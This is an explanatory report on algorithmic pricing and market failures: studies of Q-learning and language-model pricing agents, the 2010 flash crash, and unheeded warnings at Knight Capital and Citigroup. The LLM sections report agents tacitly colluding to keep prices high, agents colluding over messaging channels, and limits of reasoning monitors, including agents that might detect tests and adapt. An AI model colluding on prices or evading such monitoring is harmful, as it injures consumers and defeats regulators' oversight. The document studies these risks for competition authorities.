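*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that pricing programs can learn to collude. In it, sellers set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions, keeps a running estimate of what each one earns in each situation, and gradually favours the better ones. No one told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high level.

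Critics have questioned what this result means. Lee explains that some researchers have shown that programs can end up charging high prices because they stopped exploring too early, without any strategy to punish rivals for cutting prices. The programs also need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol retailing. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software simply helped a station set better prices, a single adopter should have gained as well. The pattern suggests that margins rose because the two programs reacted to each other. The study was observational, so other changes in the markets where both stations adopted the software could have contributed.

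### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without special training, which removes one of the main objections to the Q-learning results. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

In the main experiment, two agents running on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played the pricing game for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave written plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

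The team ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. In one, it warned the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, it reminded the agent that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the reminder about undercutting, prices averaged about 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. With the warning about profitability, prices were substantially higher, and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. A merchant could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition law.

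The result was replicated with a newer model and partly replicated with another company's. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran the first version on GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the profitability wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price fell below the competitive price. The instructions affected prices in both studies, but the size of the problem depended on the model.

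### When the sellers are not alike

Most of these experiments pit a program against a copy of itself. Real competitors may buy different software, give it different instructions and have different data. Keppo and colleagues tested how much such differences matter, using an open model based on DeepSeek-R1. They ran each condition ten times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run.

When two agents were told to value future profits, their prices settled at about 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one agent's instructions gave no weight to the future, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program left prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level, and the two never settled into a stable pattern. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one had almost no effect. Prices ended 21% above the competitive level,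 with the smaller model following the larger one.

Adding sellers weakened collusion, but less than the paper's percentages suggest. The paper reports price increases of 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five, all measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added. With four it is about 1.33, so the agents' average price of 1.63 was about 23% above it, much the same as with two. Measured as a share of the gap between the competitive price and the monopoly price, the increase was smaller with four sellers, at about 42% compared with 73% for two.

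Lee mixed models from different companies. Four sellers each used the cheapest available version of Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and each of 11 combinations played 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee's main measure is the share of the possible extra profit that sellers captured:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A market at the competitive price scores 0% and a perfect cartel 100%. The competitive price in this market was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

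| Models running the four sellers | Extra profit captured | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |

Mixing different models in a market did not reliably protect customers. Across all combinations, mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. The mix of Gemini and Claude captured a larger share than either model alone. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and tended to stop cutting while its price was still high, so the other sellers often settled near a high price too. The market with one of each model came close to competitive profits,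 but Lee expects the ranking of models to change as companies release new ones.

The same model can produce opposite results depending on how it is set up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price each round from a full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high, and consumers kept about 15% of the available benefit. Agents that updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, from summaries of their own results, ended up with prices near the competitive level, and consumers kept about 95%.

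The team then changed one feature at a time in the milder market that Fish and colleagues had used. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. Having the agent answer with a set of probabilities instead of a single price had no comparable effect. Each setting had only five runs, and their results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

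### What a competition authority could learn

#### From prices

An authority can collect posted prices without the sellers' help, but it usually doesn't know their costs, so it can't tell from a single price whether that price is too high. In the standard game, a price of 1.80 means collusion if each unit costs 1.00. Under the same demand formula, two sellers with unit costs of about 1.38 would reach 1.80 through ordinary competition.

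Profits can mislead as well. In Lee's GPT-only market, the average price was above the monopoly level and drove many customers away, so sellers earned less than they would have under competition. Judged by profits alone, the market would look fiercely competitive. Average prices can also mislead, because they can be the same whether sellers hold their prices steady or one repeatedly undercuts the other. Bichler and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators look at prices transaction by transaction.

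An investigator with a full price history may still blame the wrong firm. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices up, charging 1.85 on average, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and earned more. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would find DeepSeek, which was following Gemini. Legal action would also be difficult because antitrust rules generally require an agreement, and these programs never made one.

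Changes in prices over time are more informative than their level. The petrol study could separate the effect of one adopter from that of two because it compared margins before and after stations began using pricing software. An authority could make the same comparison in other markets if it knew when each seller had switched to automatic pricing.

#### From logs

Unlike posted prices alone, a log can show what a pricing program received and did. Bichler and colleagues want companies to record the model version, its instructions and memory, the market data it received, the price it recommended, how the system picked that price, and any human override. They want this much detail because they found in experiments that prices depended on details, such as the form of the history, that someone inspecting only the instructions would miss.

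Good logs would also let an authority run experiments. Fish and colleagues were able to return a simulation to an earlier round, change one thing and see what price the agent set next. An investigator with the same records could restore a seller's program, show it a rival's price cut that never happened and check whether it responds by cutting its own price. This would test for the threat of retaliation that sustains tacit collusion, which may never appear in market data if it deters every seller from cutting prices. The investigator would need continued access to the same version of the model. Lee and Park (2026) also suggest tests of this kind in *Faithful yet Collusive*, but warn that they may fail if an agent detects the test and adapts its reasoning.

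#### From the agents' explanations

Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose a price, and an authority could read it. Lee and Park tested how much this would help. They ran nine models in the pricing game for 300 rounds with two sellers, and eight of those models with three sellers.

The researchers compared two diagrams for each two-seller run. For the first, a separate language model listed every claim in the agent's reasoning that one thing affected another, such as a rival's price affecting the agent's own. The second came from the numbers and linked two quantities if past values of one helped predict the other. Close agreement between the diagrams meant the agent had described its own behaviour accurately. The researchers also compared the tone of the reasoning (cooperative, competitive or neutral) with how the agent had priced against its rival.

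| Model | Extra profit captured, two sellers | Extra profit captured, three sellers | Match between stated and actual links, two sellers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% | 0.86 |

Most of the six open models priced below the competitive level. Across all nine models, there was no clear relationship between collusion and how accurately a model explained its behaviour, though a moderate one could have gone undetected with only nine models and six to ten runs each. GPT-5 described its behaviour most accurately and still kept prices high. An authority that investigated only agents whose stated reasons didn't match their actions would have missed it.

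The paper's results don't support the broader claim in its subtitle, that monitoring an agent's reasoning cannot detect collusion in general. The two Claude models wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination from the text alone. The search for mismatches between reasoning and prices failed because an agent can accurately describe a harmful strategy.

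The method may also partly explain Sonnet's low accuracy score. In a typical three-seller run, its prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. A price that never moves can't help predict another price, so the statistical test will find few links even if each seller would respond immediately to a price cut. In one such run, Lee and Park found only one of six possible links, although the agents had referred to all their rivals.

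Reading what the agents write for its content can also mislead. In Lee's DeepSeek-only markets, half the runs ended near the competitive price and half ended well above it, but the agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion. The phrase therefore gave almost no evidence of which outcome had occurred. In four of the Gemini-only runs, prices froze at 3.00, and the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium although each firm earned less than half its competitive profit.

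Overseers also can't take silence about competitors as a good sign. When Bichler and colleagues gave agents full histories that included rivals' prices, 96% to 99% of the agents' written notes discussed the opponent. When the agents got summaries and couldn't see rivals' prices, 3% to 6% did. Yet in one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

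The agents' written plans do have some connection with their behaviour. When Fish and colleagues replaced the plans with sentences about avoiding a price war, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. The replacements also erased the agents' other notes, so the wording may not account for the whole effect, but this is still better evidence than a direct question. When the team asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no, although agents running on GPT-4 had already kept prices high in the experiment.

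### How much of this carries over to real markets

The experiments probably overstate the danger, because their markets have fixed costs, a handful of sellers and usually no new competitors. Garra added a seller that set its prices at random, which lowered prices more than either a warning in the agents' instructions or a simulated system of damages. The warning had the least effect and left some prices above the competitive level.

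Companies also choose whether to use a pricing program and can overrule it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave people that choice in a laboratory and found only limited evidence that the algorithms encouraged collusion. The paper argues that ignoring human adoption may exaggerate the risk. It also says its result could be a lower bound, since firms would be keener to adopt software they believed was collusive and profitable.

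Older kinds of learning software often compete well, too. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard methods against each other in their winner-takes-all market. One method tended to keep prices high, but 20 of the 21 pairings without it ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. But programs that learned only from their own results typically needed about 600,000 rounds to reach that price, which would take 68 years at one price change an hour. Such slowness makes some earlier results look unrealistic, but it is less reassuring here because the language models in these studies often settled within a few hundred rounds.

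Real markets could also make matters worse because companies' pricing agents may have email or other channels for talking to each other, which the agents in these studies lacked. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, in which models with such channels used them to collude. Lee also cites research that found pricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion among Amazon sellers, whose software was much simpler than a language model.

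No one has yet done an equivalent of the petrol study for language models. Keppo and colleagues turned to experiments partly because companies had started using these agents too recently to generate enough public data. To do such a study, researchers would need to know which sellers use the agents and when each started, and posted prices don't show either.

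## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points. The fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010), and most of it reversed within minutes. During this *flash crash*, one program set how much it sold by counting trades, many of which other programs were making with each other. To work out what had happened, financial regulators needed exchange records of every trade, including the accounts on both sides. They can get such records, whereas researchers who study online pricing usually have to infer what sellers' programs are doing from posted prices.

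Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released the official joint account on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

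### Contracts, buyers and programs

A *futures contract* is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. The contract at the centre of the crash, the E-mini, follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. When it expires, the two sides settle in cash, at $50 for each point the index has moved. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can *hedge* by selling E-minis, so that if prices fall, the profit on the E-minis offsets the loss on the shares.

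E-mini traders use an electronic *order book*, a list of offers to buy or sell that no one has accepted yet. A market has *liquidity* when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity depends partly on the offers already in the book and partly on who else would trade if the price moved a little.

Few markets can take a very large order at once, so big investors use an *execution algorithm*, a program that splits the order into small pieces and releases them according to a rule. A *high-frequency trader* is a firm whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency trading accounts among the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini in the four days they studied. In the three days before the crash, their trades made up about 34% of the volume, the number of contracts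 traded.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

Worries about European debt had already pushed prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program's target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

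At first the market absorbed the selling. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts, as did investors who meant to keep them. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares at the same time, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

The steep part of the fall began at about 2:42, according to *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a separate study with the same main title. The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the next three and a half minutes. Shortly before the low, high-frequency firms sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, competing with the program for the remaining buyers.

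The regulators' staff found that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and its rule for selling did not take price into account. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

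Some individual shares fared much worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

### How trading between firms sped up the sale

In the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 5,920 E-mini contracts a minute. At that rate, a program selling 9% of volume would sell about 533 contracts a minute and need about two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000. On 6 May the program averaged about 2,700 a minute up to the pause, roughly five times as many. Its instructions had not changed, but the volume it was counting had risen sharply.

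Part of that volume came from high-frequency firms trading with each other. Suppose one firm buys 100 contracts from the program and sells them to a second firm, which sells them to a third. No new investor has taken on any of the risk, but each sale adds 100 to the volume. The program can sell another 90 contracts for every 1,000 that the firms trade among themselves.

In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, the high-frequency firms traded 27,000 contracts but on balance bought only about 200. Their trading volume allowed the program to sell about 2,430 more contracts, roughly 12 for each one the firms had absorbed. Because the program based its selling on the previous minute's volume, it would have sold most of those 2,430 after the pause. This burst therefore probably did little to deepen the fall, but similar trading a few minutes earlier would have sped up the selling while prices were still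 dropping.

The program's sales could also feed back into its own rule. Assume that its own sales count towards volume, and that each contract it sells then changes hands k more times between firms. Each sale then allows 0.09 × (1 + k) further sales. As long as that figure is below 1, an initial 1,000 contracts grow to

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

The total is about 1,100 if nobody passes the contracts on, about 2,170 if each contract changes hands five more times, and 10,000 if each changes hands nine more times. If k is above about ten, the figure exceeds 1 and sales accelerate until the order runs out, much as the two booksellers' prices climbed once the product of their factors exceeded 1. The real value of k is hard to isolate because the same firms were also trading with everyone else.

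Albert "Pete" Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, describes the mechanism similarly in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He calls the rapid passing of contracts a "hot potato" effect and argues that it sped up the 75,000-contract sale, probably increasing the sale's temporary effect on prices.

### Why volume had seemed a reasonable guide

A rule based on volume is appealing. If most buyers intend to keep what they buy and 1,000 contracts traded in the last minute, the market has just absorbed about 1,000 contracts and can probably absorb 90 more in the next minute. When buyers stay away, volume drops and the program slows down without anyone intervening. The seller also always remains a small part of the market, which should limit its effect on the price.

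The belief that volume equals liquidity was common, but older data suggest it had weaknesses even before 2010. Timothy Johnson, a finance professor, tested it on US government bond trades from the mid-1990s and stock market records going back to 1927. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that his results contradicted the intuition that the two should go together.

On 6 May, volume was extremely high while very few buy offers were left. If 27,000 contracts were 49% of the volume in those 14 seconds, the whole market traded about 55,000, or 3,900 a second, about 40 times the usual rate. At that speed, the buy offers left in the book at 2:45:28 would have lasted roughly a quarter of a second. A program that measured only volume would have classed this as an exceptionally good time to sell.

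A large seller needs to know how many contracts other traders are willing to hold, but volume measures only how often contracts change hands. Traders exchanged 5.7 million E-minis that day, yet the high-frequency firms and the slower intermediaries, which also buy and sell all day, never held more than 6,000 between them in the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. As prices fell, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, a gap about as large as the program's own sales. Intermediaries could not have held that many contracts for long, however fast they traded.

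The trades were all real, so volume accurately recorded trading, but it was a mistake to treat it as a measure of demand. When heavy volume is about as likely with buyers disappearing as with buyers plentiful, its likelihood ratio is close to one and it should not affect the decision to sell. The price was much better evidence of trouble, but the rule did not use it. Even a crude instruction to stop after a 2% fall within a few minutes would have halted the sale before the low.

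### The dispute over the cause

CME rejected the implication that the seller had done anything wrong. In a statement quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it described the orders as genuine hedging in response to deteriorating markets. It said they made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running.

The objection is fair about the seller's motives, and prices had been falling before the program started. But the 9% figure is weak evidence that the sale was harmless. The program was set to sell 9% of volume, so if the market had traded ten times as much, the program would have sold ten times as fast and its share would have been about the same. The 1.3% figure compares a sale concentrated in a few minutes with a whole day's trading.

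Another defence of the seller is that its program never placed orders that would trade immediately, an argument Kirilenko and colleagues attribute to the market-data company Nanex. If so, the program only waited for buyers, which would normally put less pressure on the price. An earlier version of Menkveld and Yueshen's *The flash crash* (2019) contradicts this. Using trading data from Waddell & Reed, they found that half the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price.

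Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the links between markets were part of the problem. Traders who normally buy E-minis when they become cheap relative to shares may have stopped doing so, which left the large seller dependent on buyers in one market and made selling expensive. This explanation gives high-frequency firms a smaller role, but it makes volume an even worse guide, since a count of past trades doesn't show whether buyers from other markets are still there.

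#### Firms that behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the high-frequency firms' trading pattern as prices fell, but the slower intermediaries' pattern did change. They measured how the firms' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, then compared the crash with the three days before it. The data covered only completed trades, so they could not see whether the high-frequency firms had changed the orders they placed and then cancelled.

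This finding shows that the firms didn't suddenly start trading differently, but they may still have made the fall worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Kyle and his co-authors wrote that the firms appeared to have worsened the drop when they sold the contracts they had just bought.

The result also fits the argument about volume. A firm that always sells soon after it buys will trade moderately in a calm market and heavily when a large seller floods the market with contracts. Volume can therefore stop being informative even if the firms producing it don't change how they behave. An overseer who looked only for unusual behaviour by high-frequency firms might have found nothing wrong.

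Kirilenko's work shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the regulators' account. The joint findings drew on a preliminary version of it, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Aldrich and colleagues provide better corroboration because they examined every change in the visible order book, including orders that never led to a trade. They found the data consistent with the official explanation that a large and aggressive sale hit an already unsettled market. They also built a simulation that produced crashes in a similar way. As they acknowledge, nobody can rerun the day with one trader removed, and the instructions inside the other programs are not public.

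#### Orders meant for other programs to see

Five years after the crash, regulators identified another suspected contributor, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. The CFTC (2015) charged him with *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) alleged that he had created a false appearance of supply so that other traders would react to it.

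Sarao later admitted the CFTC's allegations. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program usually kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer, where others could see them but were unlikely to accept them. On 6 May it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 of its contracts traded. The orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book until he cancelled them at 2:40, about two minutes before the steep fall began.

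Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They found little or no relationship between imbalances that deep in the book and later price changes, although they could not rule out that some programs had reacted to them. He later pleaded guilty and admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, but this doesn't settle whether the market would have crashed without him. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

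A cancelled order adds nothing to volume, so his orders could have sped up the selling program only by making others trade more. But they weaken the case for the most obvious alternative to volume, which is to measure liquidity by the offers waiting in the order book, because more than a fifth of the sell offers that afternoon came from someone who didn't intend to sell. Another trader could fake buy offers in the same way. Trades are harder to fake than offers, but they can mislead even when nobody is trying to deceive, as the high-frequency firms' trading showed.

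### Pauses, then and now

CME's safeguard paused trading for five seconds when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the E-mini outside its permitted range of six index points in either direction, or roughly half a percent. The trigger did not depend on whether volume was meaningful. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The pause stopped the firms from passing contracts around and gave slower buyers a chance to place orders, though five seconds is too short for most people to work out what has gone wrong.

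Aldrich and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the recovery besides the pause, which looks like the cause because the recovery started so soon after it. As prices fell, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the public data feed later and later, with nothing to mark them as old. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, and returned when they could tell which ones were stale. The team presents this explanation as preliminary and accepts that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery, even if it was not sufficient.

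The pause applied only to futures. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares, triggered by price moves of 10% or more within five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement, known as *limit up-limit down*, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). It began as a pilot, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. Separate circuit breakers for the whole market also remain in force and are included in an exchange's March 2026 rule filing on govinfo, the US government's document archive.

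Under the share limits described in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), trades in most large companies' shares must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. A share averaging $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best offer to buy rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel it. Otherwise trading in that share stops for five minutes, which is long enough for a person to look for news or check a faulty program.

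In 2025 shares and funds reached these limits 97,195 times, and 10,763 of those led to a pause, 22.5% more than in 2024. That is about 43 pauses per trading day, so a pause alone is not a sign of a crash. Most pauses involved smaller companies. The shares of the roughly 1,000 large companies together had only about one pause every two or three days, so a pause in one of those, or in many shares at once, deserves more attention.

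Price limits contain the damage from a faulty rule but do not correct the rule. A program could still sell a fixed percentage of trading volume today, and the limits would take effect only after it had moved the price. Their advantage over the price ceiling that might have hidden the booksellers' spiral is that a pause is public and stops every program trading in that share, including those that had nothing to do with the fault.

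Protection will be weaker at night. In August 2026 the SEC approved price limits for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., expected to take effect on 6 December. The limits are generally 20% above and below recent prices, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). If a share reaches a limit, trading will not pause automatically. The exchange that lists the share will decide whether to halt trading, and a halt will last for the rest of the night session.

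## Unheeded machine warnings at Knight Capital and Citigroup

In the 2010 crash, a program relied on a signal that no longer meant what its users thought. The trading systems at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 instead accurately warned of serious mistakes while there was still time to act, but nobody acted on the warnings. Regulators later worked out which messages went where, so we can see where each warning failed.

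### Old code on one server

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. An old router feature called Power Peg used a counter to stop the child orders once the parent order was complete. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier step in the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

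In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its new router code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated older code called Power Peg. Knight intended to replace Power Peg with the new code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a second person to check.

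When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. The company put its trading loss at $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

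Another part of Knight's order system had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this to the router. The router needed only a signal to stop, so no person would have had to read or interpret the record. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have found millions of orders coming out for 212 going in, even if its builders had not known that Power Peg existed.

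### Ninety-seven e-mails before the opening

Signs of the installation mistake had appeared earlier that morning. Knight had received some orders for trading before the market opened, and from about 8:01 an internal system responded with automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of these e-mails to a group of staff. Knight had not designed messages of this type as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

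The wording may have made the warnings easier to dismiss. "Disabled" could have sounded reassuring to someone who remembered that Knight had retired Power Peg years earlier, but any message about Power Peg triggered by new orders was cause for concern.

Once the market opened, senior staff noticed that a holding account was growing unusually fast. The account took in trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

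If the unwanted positions had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Nobody watching a screen could have reacted that quickly, but an automatic limit could have. (The SEC does not report how often the account came near its limit on normal days, so a cut-off at exactly $2 million might have caused many false alarms.)

The technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old code and began running Power Peg too, which made matters worse. Nobody used the 97 e-mails to diagnose the problem. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

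### A $58 million basket entered as $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary set out to sell $58 million of European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of financial firms, both investigated the incident. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the program created a *basket*, a set of orders placed together, worth $444 billion and covering 349 stocks.

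The trader checked the total before continuing, but the field they looked at was misleading. It normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the program used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. Some came from *hard blocks*, limits that cancel an order and that no trader can override. The rest came from *soft blocks*, which warn the trader but let the order go ahead. The pop-up mixed the two types and showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. It offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling down.

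One of the soft limits applied to the basket as a whole and was set at $100 million. The basket was more than 4,000 times that amount. But the warning was at the bottom of the list and did not give the basket's value, because the market data needed to calculate it was missing. Missing data had also made the total that the trader checked wrong. The two seemingly separate safeguards depended on the same kind of information and failed together.

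The length of the list only partly explains the mistake. After overriding the warnings, the trader saw a "Final Trade Confirmation" box with a single total of about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times the intended amount, and clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
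| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the basket, and lost $48 million. The damage could easily have been greater, but the trading program was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day, so only a small part of each order had reached the market by then.

### How far the warnings travelled

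The trading system produced 284 information alerts within six seconds of receiving the orders, one for each order, because every order was above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on scheduled leave. It had handed over at 8:48 to a desk whose main job was to monitor clients' orders, and that desk did not escalate any of the alerts.

An index of continental European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and clients were asking why. The desk's staff phoned Citigroup's trading desks and searched news services for a cause. Their own monitoring tool contained the answer. It showed that all the alerts came from one desk and one trader, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

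A separate risk team watched for signs of a disorderly market. The trading system generated 234 alerts about suspended orders, but the team's software filtered out 226 of them. The FCA sometimes calls these information alerts, but its count of 226 missed suspensions matches the other regulator's. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

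The trader had found the mistake without any of these alerts. At 9:07 the trader opened a different program, which measured the desk's overall exposure to the market, to check a junior colleague's booking. It showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing rapidly, when it should have shown a positive one of $1.075 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

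Such discoveries may be common even where there are many automatic checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined failures that went unnoticed while an AI agent system's status indicators stayed green. A user found 70% of them by looking at the results. The study covered one system for eight weeks, and according to the paper, its user may have been unusually attentive.

### Accurate warnings with no effect

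All of these warnings contained information about a real fault. They were useful only if someone could still change a decision because of them, and that chance was lost for different reasons.

Knight's e-mails went to a group of people, but nobody had the job of reading them. The first arrived 89 minutes before the market opened and could have prompted an inspection of the servers in that time. If an inspection would have cost $1,000 in staff time and a missed fault $1 million, far less than the actual loss, inspecting would have been worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 0.1%. Sending more e-mails to the same group would probably have achieved little. Knight needed to make someone responsible for reading them or have a program delay the launch when they appeared.

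Citigroup's pop-up reached a person who could cancel the basket and had every reason to do so. The number of warnings was strong evidence of an error, because the orders in a correct $58 million basket of 349 stocks would have averaged about $166,000, far below the soft limit of $50 million per order. But the visible part of the pop-up held at most 18 lines, whether there were 18 warnings or 711. A short message giving the size of the basket would have been better, although the trader's response to the confirmation box suggests that even this might not have been enough.

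With the filtered alerts, by contrast, the risk team was on duty and did eventually report what it had seen, but eight alerts gave it little idea of the scale of the problem. A single line stating that one trader had 234 suspended orders would have been quicker to read than the eight alerts and much more informative. Better training could not have given the team the information that the filter had removed.

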